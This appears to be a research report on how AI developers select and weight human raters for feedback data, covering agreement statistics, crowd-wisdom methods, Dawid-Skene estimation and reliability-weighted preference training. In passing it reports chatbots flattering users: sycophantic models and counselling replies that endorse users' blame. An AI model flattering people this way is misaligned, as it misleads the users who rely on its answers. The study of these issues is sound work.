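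It is tempting to read the 9.2% as the share of answers where experts noticed something that crowd workers missed. But chance could produce a figure like this even if the two groups were identical. Suppose that 70% of experts and 70% of crowd workers prefer answer A to answer B. Two experts picked at random will both choose A 49% of the time and both choose B 9% of the time, and the same goes for two crowd workers. Among the cases where both pairs are unanimous, they will pick opposite winners 26% of the time:

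(2 × 0.49 × 0.09) / (0.49 + 0.09)² ≈ 0.26

If the split is 85 to 15 instead, the figure is about 6%. So a rate of 9.2% is quite compatible with experts and crowd workers having the same preferences. A fairer test would compare the 9.2% with the rate for pairs of one expert and one crowd worker.

Jha's second dataset, MT-Bench, contains comparisons labelled by both its creators and experts they recruited. When each group was unanimous, these two groups of specialists picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time, nearly as often as MultiPref's experts and crowd workers did.

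There is some evidence of a real difference between the crowd workers and the experts in MultiPref. Jha had three AI models judge a sample of the same comparisons, and all three agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points. Either the groups preferred different things or one of them labelled less consistently. MultiPref has no answer key, so it can't show which group's labels were better.

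Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, had an answer key, though their task was labelling German restaurant reviews, not AI outputs. They collected labels for 1,000 sentences from crowd workers, students, an AI model and an expert, and trained other models on each set of labels. They then tested those models on the answer key, which was 924 sentences that two experienced people had carefully labelled. In the simpler task, raters marked which aspects of the restaurant a sentence mentioned and whether the comment was positive. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that referred to each aspect.

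The scores below are for a Llama model trained on each set of labels. They run from 0 to 100 and combine how many of the correct labels the model found with how many of its own labels were correct.

| Source of the training labels | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| AI model | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | 86.4 | 71.5 |

The source of the labels hardly mattered for the simpler task, but on the harder one the model scored 6 points higher with the expert's labels than with the crowd workers'. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern. The expert's credentials may not explain this gap. The expert was one PhD student who had helped produce the original labels for these reviews and now corrected them instead of starting afresh. Practice with the task and its rules set this student apart. Many of the crowd workers' mistakes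 involved the rules, such as marking too many words, and some training might have fixed them.

Clients on crowd-work sites know little about workers' backgrounds, so they usually select workers by their record on the platform. For a preference test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) admitted only workers from five English-speaking countries who had completed over 5,000 tasks and had an approval rate above 97%. The approval rate, which is the share of a worker's past work that clients accepted, can overstate the quality of that work, because clients can accept work without checking it and have no correct answers to check opinions against. If clients accept almost everything, most workers will exceed 97%, and the filter will remove only the most careless.

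Little good evidence shows whether these filters find better judges of AI answers. Anthropic's preference for "master" workers, for example, rested on spot-checks. As well as filtering by approval rate, the 2023 preference test required raters to write a reason for each choice and rejected responses whose reasons were missing, very short or irrelevant.

### Errors that only trained people notice

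Someone who favours credentials can reply that outsiders can understand most of these tasks. Anyone can form a view about whether a diner liked the soup. But a layperson who reads a confident, well-written answer about a drug interaction may be unable to tell that it is wrong. Asking a hundred laypeople wouldn't help, because they would all miss the same error. Similarly, a program can run well and still contain a security flaw that only an experienced programmer would spot.

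Medicine provides the most direct tests of this argument. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions patients had asked doctors online and generated an AI answer to each. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI answers, and 44% fell into the low-accuracy group. Members of the public then rated a mix of AI and doctors' answers without knowing which were which. The public raters found the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they would be inclined to follow the advice.

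The "low accuracy" group included some doubtful cases, since an answer could land there if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". Still, the result fits the argument that laypeople miss errors that physicians catch. Clear writing may be part of the reason, since participants in a related experiment found the AI answers, accurate or not, easier to understand than the doctors'. Irrelevant cues also influenced medical experts in the study, who rated AI answers higher when they didn't know their source.

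*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a small study. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from three chatbots to 30 medical questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. But the physicians rated qualities such as medical accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated how clear, useful and trustworthy the answers seemed. The laypeople might have seen more of a difference if asked about accuracy.

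In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked two raters from a university counselling programme and 94 members of the public to label chatbot replies to people who had posted on Reddit about something upsetting. A reply can comfort the person, offer another way of seeing the situation, or endorse the person's own account of who is to blame. Endorsement can sound kind but make a quarrel worse. Both groups marked which of these behaviours each reply contained, though the public used a simplified guide.

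By majority vote, the public caught 18 of the 30 endorsements (60%) that both trained raters had marked, and 86% of the comforting behaviours. They rated replies from a chatbot playing a friend and one playing a therapist as about equally helpful, although the "friend" endorsed people's accounts more often across the larger set of replies. A developer that collected only helpfulness ratings from the public would therefore get little warning of such endorsements.

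The trained raters found endorsement hard to judge too. Their agreement (kappa) was only 0.40, compared with 0.80 for comfort. The 30 endorsements included only those that both raters noticed. A third trained rater might well have missed some of them too, so the 40% that the public missed doesn't measure how much better a trained rater would do.

Doctors can also differ in how strict they are. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians judged whether 50 AI answers showed an appropriate degree of uncertainty. One approved 52% of them and the other 70%, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.47. A developer that hired only the first clinician would train its model to a stricter standard than one that hired only the second, although both could truthfully say a clinician had checked the answers.

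A degree may also be too broad a category. Hwang and colleagues had computer science experts, almost all with PhDs, judge reports written in response to questions they knew to varying degrees. Some questions were assigned at random, and the experts chose or wrote others themselves. The depth of their knowledge affected their assessments. Similarly, a developer with questions about heart drugs should distinguish cardiologists from dermatologists, though both are doctors.

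The medical and counselling studies all use trained people's verdicts as the standard, so every disagreement counts against the laypeople, and none of the studies could have found that the laypeople were right and the experts wrong. A stricter test would need a standard independent of the experts, such as what later happened to the patients. Even so, it would be surprising if four physicians were no better than the public at spotting dangerous medical advice, and the case for requiring some relevant training on such questions seems strong. The case for preferring the most senior or most published trained applicants is much weaker.

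Some researchers shortlist applicants by credential and then judge their work. *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024) recruited people with an undergraduate or graduate degree in one of seven fields, had them mark the errors in answers to ten questions, and kept the three in each field whose work was the most relevant, clear and factually sound. Meta similarly recruited native speakers and then screened them with tests. This way, the developer doesn't have to test people who lack the necessary background or guess from CVs which of the others will do careful work.

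## Choosing raters by how far they agree with others

A developer that has shortlisted people by their degrees can then keep those whose labels tend to match the others', even on target questions. The main cost is paying more than one person to label each item, which OpenAI mostly avoided with InstructGPT.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two careful raters check 100 chatbot answers for harm, and each marks 10 as harmful. Only 4 answers are on both lists, so the raters disagree about 12 answers and agree about 88. A third rater calls all 100 harmless without reading them. This rater agrees with each careful rater on 90 answers, so a developer choosing by raw agreement would prefer the third rater to either careful one.

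*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two careful raters had each picked their 10 "harmful" answers at random, they would both have said "harmful" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both "harmless" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. For the idle rater and either careful one, chance agreement is 90%, the same as observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

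Kappa compares two raters, while *Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number, even if some skipped items. Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. On a numerical scale, it can count a large disagreement, such as 1 against 8, more heavily than a small one, such as 7 against 8. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance. A negative value means that raters disagree more than they would by chance.

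Whether raters meet an agreement threshold can depend on how the developer treats ties. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students relabel 720 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with two students on each. The students could prefer answer A, answer B or neither. They gave the same label 59% of the time, or agreed 81% of the time if "neither" counts as compatible with any choice. Kappa was 0.40 when A against B counted as a bigger disagreement than A against "neither". A rule such as "keep raters with at least 75% agreement" could therefore reject these students if only identical labels count as agreement, but keep them if "neither" is compatible with any choice.

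The same students also rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. The preference implied by a student's ratings matched the student's direct choice only 60% of the time (kappa 0.50). By raw agreement, students were hardly more consistent with themselves across the two formats than with each other within one format. Some of the disagreement between two raters therefore comes from each rater's own inconsistency, so a developer needs a fair number of shared items to tell who really disagrees more.

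Dsouza and Kovatchev could raise kappa to 0.64 by dropping the roughly 13% of comparisons with the largest disagreements, and they describe the remaining data as high-quality. But dropping disagreements raises agreement whether or not the remaining labels are right.

### Why agreement can reveal accuracy

Agreement can still be evidence of accuracy. Two raters answering a yes/no question agree if they are both right or both wrong. Let one rater be right with probability q and a peer with probability p, and suppose that their errors are independent, so that one rater's mistake on an item makes the other's no more or less likely. Then:

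P(agree) = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If a peer is right 70% of the time, a rater with 90% accuracy will agree with that peer 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), and a rater with 60% accuracy will agree 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). With enough items, the developer can tell which rater is better without knowing any of the correct answers.

Each extra percentage point of a rater's accuracy adds 2p − 1 percentage points of agreement with a peer whose accuracy is p. With p = 0.7, that is 0.4 of a point. With p = 0.5 it is zero, so every rater agrees with the peer half the time. If the peer is right only 40% of the time, less accurate raters agree with the peer more often. A rater who is right 90% of the time agrees 42% of the time, and one who is right 60% of the time agrees 48% of the time.

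In practice the developer doesn't know how accurate each peer is, so it averages each rater's agreement with all the others. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) proves that more accurate raters still have higher average agreement, as long as the others are, on average, right more than half the time. This threshold is lower for questions with more than two options if mistakes are spread across the wrong ones. With four options and evenly spread mistakes, the others need to be right only more than a quarter of the time, on average. Dawid–Skene models, which estimate raters' accuracy and the correct labels together, use the same logic.

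Real errors are seldom independent, because some items are harder than others. Kurvers and colleagues therefore ran simulations in which people's decisions were correlated to varying degrees. In nearly all of them, people who agreed more with others still tended to be more accurate, though the relationship was weaker. They also warn that this relationship can break down if decisions are more correlated in some subgroups than in others, for example if some raters share the same mistakes and the rest don't.

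They then tested the idea on four existing datasets in which the truth was known. The table shows the correlation between people's average agreement with the others and their accuracy.

| People | Decisions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | Whether to recall a woman for more tests, from 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| 40 dermatologists | Whether each of 108 skin lesions was a melanoma | 0.83 |
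| 90 forecasters | Whether each of 94 world events would happen | 0.84 |
| 99 people in a general knowledge study | Which of two cities is larger, 1,000 times | 0.84 |

These correlations are far higher than the average of about 0.19 between status and accuracy in Burgman's workshops, although the tasks and people differed too much for a strict comparison. All the dermatologists had at least five years' experience with the imaging method, yet those who agreed more with the others still tended to perform better.

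Kurvers and colleagues also chose people by how much they agreed with others on one set of cases, then measured their accuracy on a separate set. In all four datasets, 20 to 30 decisions were enough to pick out people who did clearly better than average. Groups of three who agreed more with one another also reached more accurate majority verdicts, which is a little surprising because people often recommend diverse groups. In these datasets, the good judges made similar decisions, while the poor ones erred in different ways.

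None of these datasets contains feedback on AI outputs, and in all four the average person did well above chance. People with high agreement did well overall, but when Kurvers and colleagues looked only at cases that the majority got wrong, these people were no more likely than others to be right.

### Scoring people against the crowd

Raters sometimes give probabilities instead of yes/no labels, for instance a 15% chance that a piece of advice would injure someone. Forecasting researchers usually grade such answers with the *Brier score*. For each possible outcome, they square the difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not), then add up the squares. With two possible outcomes, a perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 2.

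*Proxy scoring* puts the crowd's average forecast in place of the unknown outcome. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, illustrate one version with Himmelstein's own dissertation. Suppose he gives himself a 15% chance of finishing by the end of 2022:

- If he finishes in time, his score will be (0.15 − 1)² + (0.85 − 0)² = 1.445.
- If he doesn't, it will be (0.15 − 0)² + (0.85 − 1)² = 0.045.
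- A crowd of experts puts the chance of finishing at 25%, so his expected score is 0.25 × 1.445 + 0.75 × 0.045 = 0.395.

A rater's agreement with others can be calculated as soon as everyone has answered. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, call such measures *intersubjective* because they compare people with their peers rather than with the facts.

To test whether proxy scores identify good forecasters, Himmelstein and colleagues recruited 406 people online and asked them about the same events five times at three-week intervals. The questions covered the 2020 US election, COVID-19 and the economy. Among the 175 people who took part every time, average proxy scores correlated at 0.66 with average Brier scores. Proxy scores on one set of questions also predicted accuracy on a different set almost as well as true Brier scores on the first set did.

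Luck may explain part of that last result. A sensible forecaster who calls an event 80% likely will look bad one time in five, and with few questions, such bad luck makes it hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* points out that comparing forecasters with their peers avoids this error. That advantage matters less for most factual labels, such as whether a drug dose exceeds the safe limit, because the correct answer doesn't depend on luck.

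The forecaster with the best proxy score was about as accurate as the average of a much larger random group. The same person ranked first in every round, which could have been a fluke, so Himmelstein and colleagues also drew people at random from the top 50. These people were still more accurate than people drawn from the full sample. But choosing people by proxy score didn't make large groups any more accurate. Selection helped mostly by removing people who made big errors.

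Proxy scores also separated weak forecasters from average ones better than average ones from the best, probably because the formula favors forecasts close to the crowd's, even over more accurate ones. In the dissertation example, someone who copied the crowd's 25% would get 0.375, the best possible score. Someone with inside knowledge who correctly said 0% would get 0.5, a worse score than Himmelstein's own. A developer would do better to use proxy scores to drop its worst raters than to pick its best.

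### What happens when raters know about the rule

Once raters know that agreement affects their pay or their chance of being rehired, they have a reason to guess what others will say. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes an early computer game in which two players saw the same picture and scored points if they typed the same description. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. A developer that pays specialists for agreement gives them the same reason to withhold their specialist knowledge.

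Proxy scoring weakens this incentive when raters expect the crowd's average to be closer to the truth than their own view. If everyone else answers honestly, these raters do best by answering honestly too. This doesn't hold for a rater who thinks the crowd has missed something. Lehmann reviews an experiment that randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to one of three payment schemes for forecasts. Some received a flat payment, some earned more for accuracy, and some earned more for coming close to the predictions of "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. The last two groups were both more accurate than the first, with no significant difference between them. But the participants had good reason to think that superforecasters knew better than they did. Lehmann notes that experts with rare knowledge might respond differently if they doubted that the reference group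 shared it.

Dražen Prelec, a psychologist and economist, proposed a way to reward such knowledge in 2004. His *Bayesian Truth Serum* works as follows:

1. Each rater labels an item and predicts what share of the other raters will choose each label.
2. The developer works out the actual share for each label and the average predicted share (strictly, the geometric mean).
3. A rater's label earns the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share, so labels that are more common than people predicted earn a positive score.
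4. A rater's prediction earns more the closer it is to the actual shares.

Suppose 30% of raters call a chatbot's medical advice unsafe, but the raters as a whole had predicted, on average, that 15% would. The answer "unsafe" then scores ln(0.30 / 0.15), or about 0.69, and "safe" scores ln(0.70 / 0.85), or about −0.19. The minority scores higher, which could not happen if the developer rewarded raters for matching the majority.

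The method relies on people's own opinions being evidence of what others think. A pharmacist who sees that the advice is dangerous will expect more colleagues to notice the danger than someone who missed it would. She will therefore think the average prediction for "unsafe" is too low, which makes "unsafe" the label most likely to earn her a positive score. This holds only if she expects the others to be honest too.

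It is unclear how much this helps in practice. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for getting people to answer honestly when nobody can check their answers, and found limited and generally weak evidence that they affect those answers. He concluded that nobody should recommend them yet for use in science, policy or business. Most are very hard to explain to participants, and an incentive that people don't understand may not change what they do.

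That objection is weaker when the participants are AI models that developers can train directly on the scores. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a related method, *peer prediction*, to evaluate and train language models. An answer scores high if it helps a judge model predict another model's answer. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies the Bayesian Truth Serum to models that tell users what they want to hear. Both papers concern models' answers, and neither shows whether these scores would help a developer choose people.

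### Finding the right answer when most people are wrong

The two questions in the Bayesian Truth Serum can also help correct a mistaken majority. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and what percentage of others would say yes. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people said yes, probably because they knew Philadelphia as a large, historic city.

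The people who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them. Those who said no expected to be in the minority, presumably because they knew the capital and realized that many others didn't. Both groups therefore predicted a lot of yes votes, and the actual share was lower than the average prediction. The rule is to choose the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted, which in this case was "no."

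Prelec and colleagues explain why this should work with two imaginary worlds. In one, Philadelphia isn't the capital, and 60% of people think it is. In the other, it is the capital, and 90% think so. The majority says yes in both worlds, so you can't tell from a vote which one you're in. People know these percentages but not which world they live in, so their predictions fall somewhere between 60% and 90%, averaging perhaps 75%. If the actual share is 60%, it is below the average prediction, so the answer must be no.

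Giving more weight to confident people doesn't solve the problem. In the Philadelphia case, both sides were about equally confident. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) found that people are more confident in answers that more people share, whether or not those answers are correct. Koriat paired people who never met and used the more confident person's answer to each question. These answers were more accurate than the better individual's when most people were right, but less accurate when most were wrong.

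The surprisingly popular rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The reduction was largest for state capitals, at 48%.

The art questions show how a majority can amplify a shared error. Most modern artworks are fairly cheap, and people who work in galleries know this, so they sensibly hesitate to call an unfamiliar piece expensive. The average art professional had about a 30% chance of correctly pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority vote of the professionals was right only about 10% of the time. The vote did worse because it counted the same knowledge, that most works are cheap, once for every person.

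For general knowledge, the rule cut errors by only 14%. This was the only study that used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, and on 81% of the questions their average prediction was between a 40–60 and a 60–40 split. In the other studies, only 22% of the predictions fell in that range. When predictions are so close to even, the surprisingly popular answer is usually the popular one. A developer that hires similar workers might therefore gain little from asking a second question, which takes extra time on every item.

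The rule works only if at least a few people know the answer, so it fails when a crowd of laypeople all miss the same drug interaction. Prelec and colleagues similarly note that if what people know is misleading, the answer that fits it best can be wrong. The rule also selects answers rather than raters, although a developer could then keep the raters who most often chose the surprisingly popular label.

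### What an agreement filter removes

A simple agreement filter uses only the labels, not predictions about other people. Suppose the consensus is wrong on 20 of 100 items. One rater always follows the consensus, so they have 100% agreement and 80% accuracy. Another has a 90% chance of being right on each item, whatever the others think. On average, this rater agrees with the consensus on 72 of the 80 items where the consensus is right and 2 of the 20 where it is wrong, for 74% agreement. The filter keeps the first rater and may well drop the second, who is more accurate.

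This is consistent with the earlier formula, which assumes independent errors. A rater with 80% accuracy and independent errors would agree with this consensus only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), less than the better rater's 74%. The follower reaches 100% by making exactly the same mistakes as everyone else. Kappa doesn't help, because it corrects for how often people use each label, not for shared errors, and the follower's kappa with the consensus is 1.

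If a developer filters raters by agreement every few months, the remaining raters will become more alike, and agreement will rise even if accuracy doesn't. The researchers on the debate project could rule this out because they had the correct answers, which a developer doesn't have for the target questions. Their workers had also practiced with feedback for a week, which had probably already corrected many shared errors.

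A filter can also remove someone who isn't mistaken. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three qualified examiners grade the same 15 answers to a mock Thai bar exam, using the same questions, official answers and grading regulation. Their alpha was only 0.36, but nearly all of the disagreement came from three answers to one question about the powers of company directors.

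In each of the three answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that is decisive in the official answer. Under the regulation, a correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 out of 10 if the reasoning is "unusable" and 7 or 8 if it is "good", but the regulation doesn't specify which of these applies when a decisive section is missing. Examiner A gave the answers 1, 1 and 2, while Examiners B and C gave them between 6 and 8. Alpha was 0.73 on the other 12 answers.

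A developer that wanted more agreement would drop examiner A, which would raise alpha to 0.76 but remove the strict reading of the regulation from the data. The researchers regard both readings as legitimate, so the case doesn't show a filter removing the most accurate examiner. The sample is also only 15 answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the original alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

The same thing can happen when developers replace human raters with AI models. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave the 15 answers to 26 models. On the three disputed answers, 22 models had average scores in or near the range of B and C, three fell between that range and A, and only one came close to A, though not on every answer. A developer that picks the model that agrees most with a human panel will tend to pick one that shares the majority's reading. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models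 tended to agree with one another more than the human raters did, and they see this as a possible sign of bias and lack of diversity.

Before dropping a rater like A, a developer can check which items the disagreements are on. A careless rater will disagree with colleagues on many kinds of items, including easy ones. A was slightly stricter than B and C overall, but gave similar scores on most of the other answers, and the large differences were mostly on one question. That pattern is a reason to ask the rater for an explanation, which in this case would have revealed the gap in the regulation. If the developer wants a single standard, it can then fill the gap and have all three examiners grade the answers again. On questions of value, where people can disagree without anyone being wrong, there may be no gap to fill.

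## Estimating each rater's reliability and using it in training

An agreement filter either keeps a rater or drops them. If several people have labelled the same items, a developer can instead use those labels to estimate how often each person is wrong, then give more weight to the more accurate raters' labels. The developer doesn't need to know the correct answer to any of the items.

### Estimating the labels and the error rates together

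Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method for patient records, which contain mistakes even when nobody knows the patient's true answer. The problem is circular. To find out who is reliable you need the right labels, and to find the right labels you need to know who is reliable. Their algorithm starts with a guess and improves it in turns:

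1. Guess the correct label for each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Use the guesses to estimate each rater's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to work out how probable each label is for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting uncertain labels fractionally, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose raters A, B and C each mark the same ten chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that safe and unsafe answers are equally common and that each rater is as accurate on safe answers as on unsafe ones. The table shows how the raters split and the algorithm's result for each split.

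| Raters' labels | Number of answers | Chance the majority is right, round 1 | Chance the majority is right, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 4 | 99% | 98% |
| C disagrees with A and B | 3 | 94% | 94% |
| B disagrees with A and C | 2 | 84% | 82% |
| A disagrees with B and C | 1 | 51% | 39% |

In round 1, the majority vote supplies the labels. A matches it on nine answers, B on eight and C on seven, so their estimated accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. A disagreed with B and C on one answer. The probability that B and C are right and A is wrong is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.056, and the probability that A is right and both B and C are wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. The chance that the majority is right is therefore 0.056 / (0.056 + 0.054), or 51%.

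In round 2, the algorithm recounts each rater's correct labels using these probabilities. A gets credit for 0.49 of a correct label on the disputed answer, up from zero under the majority vote. The estimated accuracies become 89%, 76% and 63%. With these figures, the chance that B and C are right about the disputed answer falls to 39%, so the algorithm chooses A's label over the majority's.

If the algorithm keeps running on this table, it eventually estimates that A is 100% accurate, B 70% and C 60%. Ten answers are far too few to justify these estimates, so a developer needs many more labels from each person.

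The full model gives each rater a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. Suppose a rater misses 30% of unsafe answers but wrongly flags only 2% of safe ones. When this rater marks an answer as unsafe, the odds that it is unsafe rise by a factor of 35 (0.70 / 0.02). When the rater marks an answer as safe, the odds that it is safe rise by a factor of only 3.3 (0.98 / 0.30), a difference that a single accuracy figure would hide.

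### How much weight a good rater should get

If a question has two equally likely answers, raters' errors are independent, and the developer knows each rater's accuracy p, the best way to combine their labels is to give each rater the weight ln(p / (1 − p)) and choose the answer with the larger total. A rater with 90% accuracy is right nine times for every time they are wrong, so their label multiplies the odds in favour of their answer by 9. The weights are logarithms because independent labels multiply the odds, and taking logarithms turns that multiplication into addition.

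| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

One rater with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20, while five raters with 60% accuracy have a combined weight of 2.03. The one rater's label should therefore win even if all five disagree with it, although it has only about a 54% chance of being right. If a sixth rater with 60% accuracy sided with the five, their label should win instead. Someone with 50% accuracy gets no weight, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because their label is evidence for the opposite answer.

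The weights rise steeply as accuracy approaches 100%, so it is risky to overestimate a good rater. A person whose true accuracy is 90% has a 12% chance of labelling 20 items in a row correctly. A developer who took that streak as a sign of 99% accuracy would give this person more than twice the weight they should have.

### When the algorithm settles on the wrong answer

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose raters B and C learned the task from the same faulty guideline, so they always give the same label and are right 70% of the time. Rater A works independently and is right 90% of the time. B and C form the majority on every item, so the algorithm estimates their accuracy at 100% and A's at about 66%, which is how often A agrees with them. Further rounds don't change these estimates, so B and C overrule A whenever A disagrees with them, even though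 A is the most accurate rater.

The algorithm also needs a first guess that is mostly right. In the earlier table, a solution with every label reversed and each rater's accuracy swapped for their error rate would fit the data equally well. Starting from a majority vote picks the solution in which raters are mostly right. That solution is wrong if most raters are usually wrong, as with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, point out the same ambiguity in preference training and resolve it by starting with a model trained on the labels at face value.

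Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that a rater's error rates are the same on every item. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) separate lasting differences between raters from item difficulty and from passing lapses, such as those due to tiredness. They found signs of all three in a dataset where people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Dawid and Skene's model covers only the lasting differences, so it can underrate a person who happened to receive the hard items. GLAD, a successor from 2009, also estimates each item's difficulty.

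### A few good raters or many ordinary ones

A developer who can estimate accuracy still has to decide whether to pay for better raters or for more of them. Suppose one specialist is right 80% of the time and ordinary raters are right 70% of the time, with independent errors. A majority of three ordinary raters is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The specialist is right 80% of the time, slightly more often than a majority of three ordinary raters, which is right 78.4% of the time. But a majority of five is right 83.7% of the time, so if the specialist costs more than five times as much as one ordinary rater, the developer should hire the five. The calculation depends heavily on how accurate the ordinary raters are. If they are right only 60% of the time, it takes 17 of them to match the specialist.

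The crowd is worse value for money when its raters make the same mistakes. Suppose that a fifth of the items mislead every ordinary rater, for example because the wrong answer is better written, and that each rater is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.875), but a majority vote of five is now right only 78.7% of the time. Adding more raters can't raise that above 80%, so the specialist alone is as good as a crowd of any size.

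### Reliability in preference training

The Bradley–Terry formula treats all raters alike. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that gives each rater a number, β, for how closely their choices follow the scores:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, a rater with β = 1 prefers A 73% of the time, as in the original formula. A rater with β = 3 does so 95% of the time, and one with β = 0.2 only 55% of the time. Labels from a rater with a low β are weak evidence about the scores, so they change the reward model less.

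Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use a different number, η, which is the chance that a rater's label matches the preference they would have recorded without error:

P(label favours A) = η × P(A is better) + (1 − η) × P(B is better)

A rater with a low β makes mistakes mostly on close calls, while a rater with a low η, such as someone who clicks without reading, makes them just as often on obvious ones. If A's score is 5 higher than B's, a rater with β = 0.5 still prefers A 92% of the time, but a rater with η = 0.7 does so only 70%.

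RE-PO works much like Dawid and Skene's algorithm, except that the predictions of the model in training replace the other raters' labels, so one label per comparison is enough. Suppose the model gives response A a 30% chance of being better, and a rater picks A. If the rater's η is 0.8, the chance that the label is right is (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 63%. If η is 0.6, the chance is 39%. Training then pulls the model's prediction towards 63% or 39%, whereas ordinary training would pull it towards 100%. The algorithm also keeps adjusting each rater's η towards the average chance that their labels are right.

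The weakness of this approach is that it gives a rater less weight for disagreeing with the model. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the algorithm to trust the wrong labels. They didn't see this happen with the two models they used, both already trained to follow instructions. But a rater who regularly notices mistakes that the model and the other raters miss would look careless.

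Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting each rater's contribution to training by how consistently that person answers repeated, reworded or reordered questions. This would avoid comparing raters with a model or a majority, but it would still give a high weight to people who are consistently wrong.

A single number per rater also ignores specialization. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) let β depend on the question as well as the rater. They trained simulated robots on feedback from four simulated teachers, each reliable about different situations. When the algorithm put each question to the most reliable teacher for that question instead of a random one, the average reward on a walking task rose from 259 to 890. However, the researchers had given the algorithm the best teacher for every question, information that no developer has about real people.

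### How random and systematic errors change a model

Random errors make raters look more evenly split than they are. Suppose 90% of careful raters would prefer answer A, which corresponds to a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, between the reward model's scores for the two answers. If a random 20% of the labels are reversed, A wins only 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and the gap shrinks to about 1.05. The reward model still ranks A first, but training pushes the language model less strongly toward answers like it. The developer can partly compensate by reducing the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

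Systematic errors push the scores in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) calculates the effect of raters whose judgement shifts because of distressing working conditions. If 20% of labels come from such raters, and the shift makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer, overall support for it rises by 3 points (0.2 × 0.15), however many labels the developer collects. Raters then split 53 to 47 between two equally good answers, and the reward model scores the preferred one 0.12 higher.

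Training can enlarge that lead. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of producing the favoured answer rather than the other by exp(0.12 / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, the factor is about 3.3. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that raters shift in this way and have no data showing it, but the same algebra applies to any bias that raters share, such as a preference for long answers.

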